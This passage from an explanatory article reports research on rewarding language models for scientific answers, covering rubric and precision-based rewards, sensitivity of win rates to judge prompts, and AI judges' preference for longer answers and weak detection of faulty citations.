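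| AI judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Precision and recall | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The third row suggests that adding a line about accuracy may not fix a rubric. The two general criteria, which required every part of the answer to be needed and every claim to be correct, hardly helped. They were two items on a long list, and they are all-or-nothing, so once an answer contains one error, more errors don't lower the reward further, whereas the precision term lowers it with each error.

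The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. When Ryu and colleagues repeated some comparisons with a different prompt, the win rate of one variant of their method rose from 14.3% to 65.2%. The full method also did well under the second prompt, with a win rate of 84.8%. The reduction in length doesn't depend on any judge.

The gain in factual accuracy is smaller than it appears in the table. The new reward raised factual correctness by 0.76 points on the seven-point scale compared with the rubric-only rewards, but the precision term only reversed the loss caused by rubric training, returning accuracy to about the original model's level. The grader had no sources to consult, so it can't penalise a wrong date that it doesn't recognise as wrong. The method also lowers the reward when an answer includes a true and useful sentence that no rubric criterion calls for, whereas previously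 such a sentence earned nothing.

### AI judges without sources

Asking a language model for an overall preference, as in the fourth row, avoids the long list of things to include. But these judges can also prefer longer answers. Hou and colleagues gave four of them the same pairs of scientific answers that their experts had compared. On ResearchQA, increasing an answer's lead in length by one standard deviation raised its chance of winning by 9.1 percentage points with Llama, 11.2 with Gemma and 5.9 with Qwen, with the other measured features held fixed. The fourth judge, a Skywork model trained to compare answers, showed no reliable preference for length. On SciArena, Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers even though the experts didn't.

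These judges probably learned from human preferences during their own training, so their bias towards length may have come from annotators. Telling them not to favour length doesn't fix this. When the researchers added that instruction to the prompt, at least 97% of the judges' decisions stayed the same.

The judges saw the answers but not the papers they cited, and a further experiment shows how much they could tell from the text alone. Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each pair. Scrambling the words of the titles or changing the publication years to wrong ones made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer that answer. Attaching each title to the web address of a different paper reduced the preference by only 2 to 4 points, because the judges could see a scrambled title but would have had to open a mismatched address to notice the error. Hou and colleagues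 recommend giving AI judges tools to retrieve the cited documents, which human annotators can already open.
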